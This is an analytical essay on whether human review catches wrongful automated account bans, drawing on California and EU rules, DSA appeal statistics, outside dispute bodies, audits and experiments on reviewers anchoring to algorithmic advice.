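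California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition of a human reviewer. Under its rules on automated decision-making technology, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it and any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If no reviewer meets this standard, the business must tell people about the technology and normally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

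California's rules cover decisions about work, housing, education, health care and financial services, so they could apply to an Uber driver's account but not to an ordinary social media account. Much of the customer data held by banks and payment firms also falls outside California's privacy law, because a federal financial privacy law already governs it.

The table compares what each rule requires when it applies to an account closure.

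| Rule | Must a person make the original decision? | Must a person be involved afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, on request, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| DSA, Article 20(6) | No | Yes, if the user complains |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes, if the worker asks for a review |
| UK Act of 2025 | Usually not | Yes, on request |
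| California | No, but the person can usually opt out of automation | Yes, if the business offers an appeal in place of the opt-out |

When a platform bans them, most Americans have no legal right to reasons, an appeal or a human reviewer, because no general federal law grants one. As with US bank accounts, what they can demand depends mainly on the agreement they accepted. Section 230, a federal law, also protects platforms from many lawsuits over what they publish or remove, and courts have often relied on it to dismiss claims by banned users. This is why users in the American press cases turned to unusual remedies, such as messaging Meta employees on LinkedIn. A large platform may offer its EU complaint system to users elsewhere, but it can also withdraw it.

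### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 such policies and found three approaches: restricting fully automated decisions, requiring that staff have discretion to overrule the software, and requiring that human involvement be meaningful.

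Green argues that each approach depends on oversight that people mostly can't provide. An organization can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by involving a person who adds nothing. Discretion lets people correct the software, but they often use it badly, as some bail judges did. Requirements for meaningful involvement usually call for training, explanations or the authority to disagree, but Green found little evidence that these enable people to tell good advice from bad. Explanations can even make people trust a wrong answer more.

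Green's second claim is that human oversight does harm by making a faulty system look acceptable. An agency that would never dare to let an algorithm cut off benefits by itself can adopt the same algorithm once an official has to approve each case. When the system goes wrong, the agency can blame the official, and the vendor can say that its product only gave advice. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but it has a political purpose, because the official's role deflects objections before the system is switched on as well as blame afterwards.

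Uber's defence fits the argument. The company cited two employees in Kraków as the reason its decisions fell outside Article 22, and the first court agreed. Google's assurance that its team reviews every appeal similarly makes a permanent ban sound safe to the public, without showing how often the team finds a mistake.

Green would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that people could do this. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could refuse approval. For the marketplace, this would mean testing the explosives filter together with its reviewers before launch. If reviewers upheld most flags on gunpowder tea in the test, the company couldn't list human review as a safeguard.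 It would have to fix the filter, redesign the review or choose a milder penalty.

The proposal suits a benefits office better than Instagram. A city council can vote on software that the city buys, but no elected body approves Meta's classifiers. Many people would be alarmed if one did, since a government that can approve moderation software can also shape what the software removes. A regulator could demand the evidence without approving the rules themselves. The EU's AI Act takes a little of this approach by requiring high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. But its high-risk list doesn't include ordinary content moderation and specifically excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

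Green's reading of the evidence is also open to challenge. The call screeners in Allegheny County and the PayPal employee who asked about "Iran" seem to have improved on the software by using information it lacked. Green could fairly reply that most oversight laws don't guarantee reviewers such information. That would be a reason to write the laws differently, as the Platform Work Directive partly does, but it wouldn't show that reviewers can never oversee software effectively.

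Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a person may play in an automated system, of which correcting mistakes is only one. Others include slowing the system down, giving a reason for the outcome, and treating the person affected with dignity. They agree with Green that lawmakers too often add a human without specifying a purpose. They argue that a law should name the role and give the human what that role requires. For example, a reviewer needs a telephone and a common language to listen to a banned driver, but catching the classifier's errors requires evidence the classifier never saw.

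This defence works better for some banned users than for others. Dignity alone would not have given Mark his Google account back, and he would presumably choose a correct decision over a courteous hearing. Huq (2020) reaches roughly that conclusion in *A Right to a Human Decision* and suggests that people would often be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. But his proposal requires that outsiders be able to check the calibration, and Meta's published figures comparing its models with its reviewers are far from enough to do this.

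The two sides are closer than they sound. Green wants proof that human oversight works before anyone relies on it, and the Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber because Uber had no such proof. But Green would demand the proof before the first ban, while the drivers had to lose their income and sue before anyone asked for it. The DSA sits somewhere in between. It requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and to report how many complaints led them to reverse a decision, but not how often their reviewers confirm a wrong flag.

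## What appeals find and what they miss

A reviewer's confirmation is evidence against a user only if the reviewer would probably have rejected a wrong flag. The detector in the earlier base-rate example raises 9,500 right flags and 49,950 wrong ones, so 16 percent of its flags are right. Suppose a reviewer confirms 98 percent of the right flags and 90 percent of the wrong ones. The confirmed flags then include 9,310 right ones and 44,955 wrong ones, so the share that are right rises only to 17 percent. The company can truthfully tell all of these users that a person confirmed the decision, although about five in six did nothing wrong.

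A more careful reviewer also confirms 98 percent of the right flags but only 10 percent of the wrong ones. This time 4,995 wrong flags survive, and precision rises to 65 percent. In general:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of right flags confirmed / share of wrong flags confirmed)

The odds are the number of correct flags for each wrong one. A confirmation from the careful reviewer multiplies these odds by 9.8, and one from the other reviewer multiplies them by about 1.09. Someone who confirms everything leaves the odds unchanged, so that person's approval carries no information.

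Each of the two reviewers clears 190 guilty accounts, so a company that checks its reviewers only by looking for violators they let go will give both the same score.

### Asking a second reviewer

An appeal would remove many of the remaining errors if the second reviewer were as careful as the first and made entirely unrelated mistakes. Only about 500 wrong flags would then survive both reviews, and precision would reach 95 percent. But the two reviewers' mistakes are probably related, because the first review has already removed the easy cases.

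Suppose any reviewer could clear 90 percent of the wrong flags from what is on the screen, as with history books in the explosives queue. The other 10 percent look correct unless the reviewer learns something the screen doesn't show. The first reviewer clears the 90 percent, so only the other 10 percent can reach an appeal, and a second reviewer looking at the same screen will confirm nearly all of them. In the table, all second reviewers are assumed to confirm 98 percent of the correct flags.

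| Second review | Right flags left | Wrong flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,310 | 4,995 | 65% |
| Same evidence, confirms 95% of the remaining wrong flags | 9,124 | 4,745 | 66% |
| User's evidence added, confirms 30% of them | 9,124 | 1,499 | 86% |
| Unrelated mistakes, confirms 10% of them | 9,124 | 500 | 95% |

A third or fourth reviewer who sees the same information would add even less than a second. Earlier decisions may also influence later reviewers. According to the Oversight Board, when users report an account, Meta reviews its strike history along with its profile picture, name and a limited number of recent posts.

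Google's three confirmations in Mark's case are weaker evidence of guilt than three independent judgments would be, because the first two may have rested on little more than the same photographs.

Google's current rules allow new evidence in a second appeal. A user who loses a first appeal against a ban over child abuse material can submit another with more information, which a Google reviewer evaluates. Google closes any later appeals. Mark's two appeals, the second with a police report, would have been within the limit. But a user who made both appeals in the first week would have none left when the police cleared them.

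### Meta's missing text box

Until recently, Facebook and Instagram users in the EU may have had no proper way to add evidence to an appeal. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users effectively challenge its moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the appeal forms on both platforms did not appear to allow explanations or supporting evidence. A user could not, for example, attach a document proving that a Facebook page belonged to them.

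If the Commission was right, an appeal to Meta was close to what the second row of the table describes. A tea seller could ask for another look at her listing but could not explain what gunpowder tea was, so the person or system deciding her appeal would have had to know already.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

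This small change could have large effects. Three files are enough for an employer's letter confirming that a job advertisement is real, or for a doctor's request for a photograph. But Russo named the dataset in his first appeal to Google and still lost, so letting users submit evidence is not enough. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, wants Meta to say who will examine the attachments and how much of the work it will automate. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. According to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Repro Uncensored recorded more than 700 reports of censorship across Europe in 2026, and the account holders said their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed.

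The Commission never reached a final decision on whether the old forms broke the law. It told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant, and that it could open new proceedings. It currently has none open on Meta's content moderation or complaint routes.

### What platforms reverse

Platforms reverse many decisions when users appeal. According to the European Commission, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in the first two years of the DSA and won 30 percent of the time, which amounts to nearly 50 million reversals.

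In February 2026, the largest platforms began publishing more detailed figures in a common format. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes had fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1 percent, though the rates varied greatly.

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
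| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

These totals cover complaints of every kind, so they don't give a reversal rate for account bans. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, also counts posts and accounts together. In the same half-year, it approved 3,488 user appeals and rejected 3,935, a reversal rate of 47 percent, excluding 865 duplicates.

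The overall reversal rate is also uncertain because Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. The combined rate would fall to about 28 percent if Google Search rejected every complaint and rise to about 56 percent if it granted every one.

A seller may win an appeal by supplying a certificate that was missing the first time, in which case the original decision was reasonable on the evidence available. The platforms' figures don't separate these reversals from corrections of plain errors, so the marketplaces' very high reversal rates don't necessarily mean that nine in ten of their removals are mistakes.

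Maynard's figures don't show whether YouTube's low rate is due to an extraordinary number of junk complaints or to reviewers wrongly rejecting valid ones. The DSA lets a platform temporarily stop handling complaints from someone who often files manifestly unfounded ones. YouTube reported 1,516,915 of these suspensions in the half-year, out of 1,654,304 across all the large platforms. That may reflect junk complaints, but YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, and a user whose appeals its reviewers have wrongly rejected can look much like someone who files junk.

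### Why the overturn rate misleads

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to an error rate that platforms calculate themselves. But it isn't a very good measure of error, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those penalised.

Suppose a platform bans 100,000 accounts and 10,000 of the bans are wrong. Suppose also that 40 percent of the wrongly banned users appeal, along with 10 percent of the others, who may hope for leniency or disagree with the rule. The platform then gets 13,000 appeals, 4,000 of them from innocent users. A perfect reviewer overturns those 4,000 bans, or 31 percent of the appeals. A reviewer who confirms 90 percent of the wrong bans overturns only 400, or 3 percent of the appeals.

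The platform with the second reviewer might publish its 3 percent overturn rate as proof that its bans are accurate. They could be, since the rate would also be 3 percent if only 790 of the 100,000 bans were wrong and the reviewer was perfect.

| Wrong bans | Wrongly banned users who appeal | Review of those appeals | Overturn rate | Wrong bans left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | Perfect | 31% | 6,000 |
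| 10,000 | 40% | Confirms 90% | 3% | 9,600 |
| 790 | 40% | Perfect | 3% | 474 |
| 10,000 | 10% | Perfect | 10% | 9,000 |

In the last row, the appeal form is so discouraging that wrongly banned users are no more likely to appeal than correctly banned users. The bans and the reviewer are the same as in the first row, but the overturn rate is two-thirds lower. A company can therefore lower its overturn rate without correcting any mistakes, by making appeals harder to file.

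High reversal rates are ambiguous too. A reviewer who reversed 31 percent of the 13,000 appeals at random would match the perfect reviewer's rate, but would leave 2,760 innocent users banned and restore 2,790 accounts that had broken the rules.

The share of appeals that succeed can be far from the share of decisions that are wrong. Meta estimates that about 8 percent of its enforcement actions on Instagram are wrong, yet it reversed 40 percent of the decisions users contested there. Both figures could be right if wronged users appeal more often than others. Suppose 800 of 10,000 actions were wrong, and 40 percent of the wronged users appealed but only 5 percent of the others did. A perfect reviewer would then reverse about 41 percent of the appeals. The comparison is rough because one figure is worldwide and the other covers the EU, and they come from different periods. The figures could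 also fit a system less accurate than Meta estimates, with reviewers who miss some of its errors.

The only way to distinguish these possibilities is to recheck a random sample of all bans, including those that users didn't appeal. Even if every appeal were decided correctly, 6,000 of the 10,000 wrong bans would remain in place because those users never appealed.

### Outside review by Appeals Centre Europe

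A reviewer outside the company has no strike targets to meet and no colleague's decision to protect. The DSA lets EU users take a dispute to a certified independent body without first complaining to the platform. The body can recommend a different outcome, but the platform doesn't have to follow it. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, has its review team in Dublin and covers platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its service is free to users because platforms pay for it.

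Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed material and judges whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. For a banned account, it requests the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform supplies nothing within 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user in a default decision. From April 2025 to March 2026, it overturned 59 percent of the platform decisions it could examine, according to its *Transparency Report*.

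Most of that 59 percent concerns posts that platforms left up after someone reported them, not wrong flags. Such posts made up about three-quarters of the decisions the Centre examined, and it disagreed with the platform on 63 percent of them, mostly because the platform had missed a violation such as hate speech. For posts that platforms had removed, the Centre overturned 52 percent of nearly 600 decisions. The rate was 65 percent under rules on restricted goods, the closest to the rule applied to the gunpowder tea, but that figure comes from only 100 cases.

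Banned users had far less chance of a real review. By March 2026, individuals had sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which more than 5,000 fell within its scope. The Centre received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 cases, and it overturned 35 percent of those bans. The three platforms in the table account for nearly all of them.

| Platform | Bans examined | Bans overturned |
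|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 56 | 25 (45%) |
| Instagram | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| TikTok | 56 | 14 (25%) |

The 35 percent figure can't be generalized to all bans, or even to all disputed bans. The Centre examined less than 3 percent of the eligible cases, and the platforms determined which ones by supplying the content or failing to. If they sent material more quickly when they felt sure of a ban, the true rate of wrongful bans among disputed cases is higher. It could also be lower, for instance if the worst offenders' content was the hardest to retrieve. Twenty Instagram cases are also too few to support firm conclusions.

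Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram bans. Sometimes platforms told the Centre that they could not find the content, even though the user had provided all the details the platforms had agreed were necessary. Sometimes they sent only the text of the user's profile, which was little help. In other cases they argued that outside bodies had no power to review bans for repeatedly sharing content that may have broken the rules. The Centre disputes that argument.

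Some of the gaps may have a more innocent explanation. Most of the eligible bans were for breaches of what platforms call account policies, which can cover matters such as fake identities and linked accounts. For a ban like Noah's, which Google attributed to security signals, there might be no offending post to send. The platform should still be able to supply the signals, but a procedure built around the last piece of content doesn't clearly require it to.

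That procedure can also miss errors in a strike system. If the marketplace sent an outside reviewer only the tea shop's third listing, the reviewer could find that the third strike was wrong, but the first two would remain on the account unless somebody examined them too.

### Winning by default

The Centre made 7,378 default decisions during the year, 72 percent of its total. Each counts as a win for the user, but it shows only that the platform didn't send the evidence, not whether the platform was right. The Centre says frustrated users write to it every week.

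Default decisions also explain why some statistics about outside review make platforms look so bad. By Maynard's count, 6,641 of 7,770 decisions by outside bodies (85.5 percent) went against the platform in the second half of 2025, across all the large platforms. Maynard suggests that the cases reaching this stage may be stronger, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too leniently. Missing material is probably a bigger factor. Appeals Centre Europe's overturn rate would rise from 59 to 88 percent if it included default decisions.

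Very few users take a dispute outside the platform. Platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints they had decided internally. Some users probably give up, and others may never learn that the option exists. The Centre says platforms do too little to tell users about it.

It also cannot take some of the cases that matter most here, because its scope excludes child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation and copyright. An EU user in the position of Ryan, the London teacher, would have had to appeal elsewhere, and so would someone banned after a hacker posted illegal images. Hungary's dispute body has also rejected cases about accounts suspended after a hack, because it could not identify a separate decision to challenge. The users who most need someone to distinguish them from an offender may therefore be unable to get an outside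 review.

The Centre's latest results cover October 2025 to September 2026, overlapping the earlier ones by six months. It received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74 percent of the decisions it could examine, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The increase from 59 percent may be due more to a change in the cases than to worse moderation. Between April and September 2026, more eligible disputes were about fraud and scams than about any other subject. In the earlier report, the Centre disagreed with platforms in 80 percent of cases about scam content they had left up.

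Meta has become somewhat better at sharing content about suspended accounts, but the Centre says that banned users on all platforms still often cannot get a meaningful outcome. Google's record is worse. YouTube, which Google owns, told the BBC in May 2026 that it had agreed to share disputed content with the Centre, according to a report republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Over the year to September, the Centre requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google and received two.

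### When the platform ignores the ruling

A user who wins an appeal still needs the platform to act on the decision. One TikTok user in Romania lost an account over a post that supposedly broke the rules on hate speech. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended restoring it and removing the strike. TikTok said it had complied, but the Centre often doesn't hear what happened after its decisions.

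User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks compliance more systematically. Its 2025 figures appear in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Two of the five writers work for User Rights and the other three for a company that sells moderation software, so all five have an interest in showing that the system is worth using. The figures are still the best available comparison of how platforms respond.

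User Rights calculates how often a platform ends up handling content as User Rights recommended. The rate includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform's decision, so a platform that ignored every ruling against it could still score above zero. The overall rate was 64.9 percent, with TikTok close to 90 percent and Meta at about 13 percent.

The users' success rate was lower. People who complained about TikTok got what they wanted 69 percent of the time, whether that was restoring their own content or removing somebody else's. The figure was 53 percent for LinkedIn and below 7 percent for Meta's platforms. A user could therefore win a case against Meta at User Rights and probably still not get the post or account back.

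User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded, and in 72.1 percent of those with a substantive legal review. As at Appeals Centre Europe, missing information was common. Of the cases in which User Rights needed the platform to supply restricted content, it decided 66 percent without enough information for a full review, nearly all of them in the user's favor.

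At the start of a dispute, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. The most encouraging figure is that platforms reversed themselves at this stage, before any ruling, in 35.8 percent of completed cases. The share ranged widely, from around 2 percent at one platform to more than half at another.

These early reversals fit the idea that new evidence makes a second review worthwhile, since the platform receives an explanation it may not have considered. But the outside body's involvement may matter as much as the explanation. A platform might restore a post because arguing would take longer, or because it gives such cases to better staff. Some users may have gone straight to User Rights without an internal appeal, in which case this was their first human review. Eder and colleagues don't report how many of the reversals concerned banned accounts.

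Delays make these successful appeals less useful. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to reach a decision in the year to March 2026, though it says it has since cut that time by about two weeks. A business that depends on Instagram for customers may not survive two months without it, and even then a default decision may change nothing.

### A test case that Meta chose

The Oversight Board's June 2026 ruling on the account that had threatened a journalist was its first on an account ban, and could have helped fill the gap. The decision to uphold the ban is persuasive for that account, which had a long history of violations. Meta had restricted it ten times before the ban, seven of them for 30 days, though each restriction only stopped the owner from broadcasting live.

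The case is very weak evidence about bans in general. Meta chose it and referred it to the Board, and a company has little reason to refer a ban it thinks is wrong. The Board also had no statement from the account holder. Accepting the case was still reasonable, because it raised the hard question of how to protect a threatened person without banning people too readily.

Most of the more than 750 eligible public comments came from users with complaints. Many said that Meta had banned them for child exploitation and that they had never posted anything like it. Others said that hackers had used their accounts, or that Meta had banned the new accounts they created to pay for customer support. The Board did not investigate these bans and called the evidence about rapid rejections anecdotal. People who had lost accounts had a strong reason to write in, so the comments show that the grievance is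 widespread but not how many of the bans were wrong.

The Board set out principles for the whole industry but made no formal recommendations to Meta because the case was a pilot. Several of the principles would give appeal reviewers new information. Users should be able to explain in writing why the decision was wrong, and still see the company's reasons and the relevant exceptions after losing the account. The Board also suggested that platforms explore labels such as "it's satire" or "it's news reporting", which would let users point the reviewer to the right exception. A label could help with a news photograph that matched a database of propaganda, but it would be less useful to someone whose innocence depended on a private message the reviewer couldn't see.

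The Board also objected to the lack of penalties between a restriction and a permanent ban. Meta told it that Instagram does not temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules. The Board proposed making an account read-only for a set period, so that the owner could see it but not post. A temporary penalty would limit the harm when a reviewer wrongly confirms a violation, even if no appeal found the mistake.

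Banned users still cannot appeal to the Board directly, but it expects to issue formal recommendations in future account cases.

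## Whether audits and redesigned reviews catch the errors

A company can recheck its decisions to look for wrongful bans without waiting for users to appeal. It can also redesign the review so that reviewers are more likely to disagree with the machine when it is wrong. Rechecking rests on well-understood statistics. The evidence on redesign is weaker, because most of it comes from volunteers judging invented court cases, photographs of meals or students' test scores.

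### Rechecking bans blind

The most direct way to estimate how many bans are wrong is a blind review, in which the reviewers don't know what the machine or an earlier reviewer decided. A marketplace could do it like this:

1. List every permanent ban from the past three months, including those nobody appealed, and draw cases at random.
2. Build a file for each case with the listings, the account's history, the full rule with its exceptions, and anything the owner has written.
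3. Remove the flag, the score, the highlighting and all earlier decisions.
4. Mix in accounts that the marketplace never banned.
5. Have two people decide each case separately, and send their disagreements to a third.
6. Reveal the original decisions and count the bans that the blind reviewers would not have imposed.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but without it, hiding the verdict achieves little because the reviewers know that every account in the queue was banned.

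The number of cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. If *p* is the expected share of wrong bans and *e* is the acceptable margin of error, the usual formula for 95 percent confidence is:

cases needed = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

The marketplace needs about 1,825 cases (3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01²) to estimate a wrongful-ban rate of about 5 percent to within one percentage point. If the total number of bans is large, it hardly affects the sample size. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, about 7,300, and a separate one-point estimate for each of 15 rules would take about 27,000. If two people spend ten minutes each on a file, 1,825 cases take about 600 hours, plus the time spent on the accounts mixed in. A company that suspends hundreds of thousands of accounts a year can spare that time.

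The margin of error covers only chance in drawing the sample. Blind reviewers also make mistakes, which can offset each other in the estimated error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bans are wrong, and the blind reviewers reject 70 percent of the wrong bans and 2 percent of the correct ones. They will reject 35 wrong bans and 19 correct ones, which gives an estimated error rate of 5.4 percent. This is close to the true rate of 5 percent, but more than a third of the rejected bans were correct, so the marketplace should investigate each of those 54 cases further before it restores any accounts.

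Hiding the verdict also doesn't give reviewers the evidence they lack. A blind reviewer who saw Mark's photographs of his son but not his messages to the clinic might well have banned him again.

### Innocent accounts in the queue

Airports use another method to test baggage screeners. Software known as threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that it was a test. The software records both hits and misses. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could not otherwise measure how often its screeners would miss one.

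A platform can add seeded cases, which have known right answers, to its review queue in the same way. To measure wrong confirmations, it has to reverse the airport's test and insert innocent accounts with a false flag. Staff collect accounts that they have investigated thoroughly and know to be innocent, change the names, attach a realistic flag and score, and add the cases to the queue at an ordinary pace. The platform records the reviewer's decision, but it has no effect on a real user.

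If reviewers confirm 140 of 200 seeded innocent accounts, they confirm an estimated 70 percent of wrong flags. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 6 percentage points either way. Unlike an overturn rate, this estimate doesn't depend on which users choose to appeal. It can also be used to calculate how much review improves accuracy. In the base-rate example, 16 percent of the machine's flags were right. If reviewers confirmed 98 percent of the right flags and 70 percent of the wrong ones, only 21 percent of the confirmed flags would be right.

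Two hundred seeds are enough to judge a queue but not its individual reviewers. With 20 reviewers, each would get only ten seeds, and the result for someone who confirmed seven of them would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The platform also needs seeds that actually break the rule, since otherwise a reviewer who cleared everybody would get a perfect score.

Reviewing 200 seeds at 30 seconds each takes less than two hours. Most of the work is establishing that the accounts are innocent, and the way they are chosen can distort the result. The easiest ones to find are mistakes the company has already discovered, for instance through successful appeals. This leaves out mistakes that nobody caught, so reviewers may do worse on real cases than on the seeds. The opposite happens if the seeds come only from notoriously difficult cases.

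### Reviewers who never disagree

A company can also search its records for reviewers who confirm everything. It should first assign cases at random within each queue, so that reviewers get a similar mix. Even a perfect reviewer of the explosives queue would rarely confirm 100 cases in a row, so a run that long justifies a closer look, such as a blind recheck of the reviewer's recent cases.

When reviewers rarely disagree with a tool, the low rate can be hard to interpret. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a risk tool for prisoners, only 3.2 percent of the time. Yet only 18 percent of the inmates it rated high-risk went on to reoffend, a figure officials don't see when they use the tool. These numbers suggest rubber-stamping but don't prove it, because the 3.2 percent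 covers inmates at every risk level, and officials may have been right to accept most of the low ratings.

The reviewer may also not be to blame. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and advisers were allowed to change its result. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Tracking only the advisers' decisions would not have revealed this pressure from managers.

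Setting a minimum rate of disagreement would be worse than doing nothing, since a reviewer could meet it by clearing accounts at random. Asking for better records is more promising. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every important decision come with the condition that would have reversed it. The tea reviewer might write, "I would clear this if the product were a food." An auditor could then see from the brewing instructions in the listing that this condition was met. Lumbroso developed the idea for supervising AI agents that write software and illustrates it with a handful of projects, so nobody yet knows whether it would work at 400 decisions a day.

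### Just above and below a bank's threshold

Banks test the software's threshold through what they call above-the-line and below-the-line testing. Suppose a monitoring model gives each customer a risk score and raises an alert at 80. The bank draws 300 customers who scored from 80 to 84 and 300 who scored from 75 to 79. Investigators examine all 600 without seeing the scores.

If reviewers find 30 suspicious customers above the threshold and 25 below it, the threshold runs through the middle of a suspicious group, and the bank should probably lower it. If they find two above and none below, the bank could consider raising it to spare some innocent customers an investigation. But even if reviewers find none in a sample of 300 customers below the threshold, the true share could still be as high as about 1 percent. If 20,000 people had scores just below the threshold, that would mean up to 200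 missed suspicious customers.

A platform could use the same test to find out how much abuse a higher threshold would miss. But the test relies on the bank's own investigators for the right answers, and they can miss a launderer. Changing the threshold also can't correct an error that gets the maximum score. For example, a name matcher gives that score to a customer with exactly the same name as a sanctioned person.

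### What the Digital Services Act's auditors check

Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) calls this one of the law's most significant innovations, because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms report about themselves. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on the platform's compliance (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable.

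In the published reports, an audit starts with the company's own statement that it complies. X (2025) makes such a statement, and its auditor then tries to obtain "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for confidence that is high but not absolute. The company can also influence what compliance means. In the audit report for its Play store, Google (2025) lists interpreting the law and developing benchmarks among its own responsibilities. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), the first round of reports, which 19 companies published at the end of 2024, also included platform-defined benchmarks.

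An audit can confirm that a review procedure exists without testing whether it corrects mistakes. The DSA says that qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints. A hypothetical platform could take this to mean that a manager reads a monthly summary, and an auditor could confirm that the manager had read all 12. The platform might then pass even if its reviewers confirmed 70 percent of wrong flags.

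Auditors do sometimes find against the platforms. KPMG, an accounting firm, compared the 2025 reports on 21 platforms and two search engines and found that content moderation duties received more negative opinions than any other part of the law. KPMG has a stake in the system because it audited TikTok in the first round, as *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) notes. A critical auditor can also lose the client. X replaced its first auditor, the relatively critical FTI Consulting, with another firm, BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The Observatory sees this as a way to avoid carrying out FTI's recommendations. Companies change auditors for other reasons too, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a motive to be lenient.

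Article 37 requires auditors to give an opinion on compliance, but not to estimate how many bans were wrong. Auditors could still recheck a random sample of bans while testing the complaint system, but it is unclear whether any have done so.

The DSA's public database doesn't fill the gap. Platforms must send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, including account suspensions, and the Commission publishes it. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Researchers can use the statements to compare how often platforms cite each rule or rely on automation.

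The published statements don't show whether a decision was right. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested their format against ten questions that a good decision record should answer. Every statement shows whether the decision was automated, and platforms must describe the facts they relied on, but no field would let a reader work out the decision again from the evidence. For the tea shop, the database might show that the marketplace had removed a listing under its explosives rule after an automated flag, but not the listing itself. The database has a good reason for this limit, because it must exclude personal data, but as a result only someone with access to the platform's own files can do a blind review.

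### Deciding before seeing the answer

Redesigning the review might prevent some errors that an audit would otherwise have to find. For example, reviewers could give their own verdict before seeing the machine's. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements about three invented crimes. In each case, the statements pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

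Half the participants gave their own judgment first and then chose whether to confirm or change the AI's rating. The other half did these two steps in the opposite order. Participants could answer "high", "medium" or "low". The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
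| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Judging a case before seeing the AI's rating clearly helped until the rating appeared. The accuracy of the group that judged first then fell from 66.2 to 43.2 percent, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2 percent. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating again made better judgments when the AI was wrong, but the two groups were about equally accurate once they had confirmed or changed the rating.

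Few people in either group accepted the AI's wrong rating outright. Most of those who gave a wrong answer chose "medium". A reviewer deciding on a ban usually has no middle option, and one who has become unsure may leave the flag in place.

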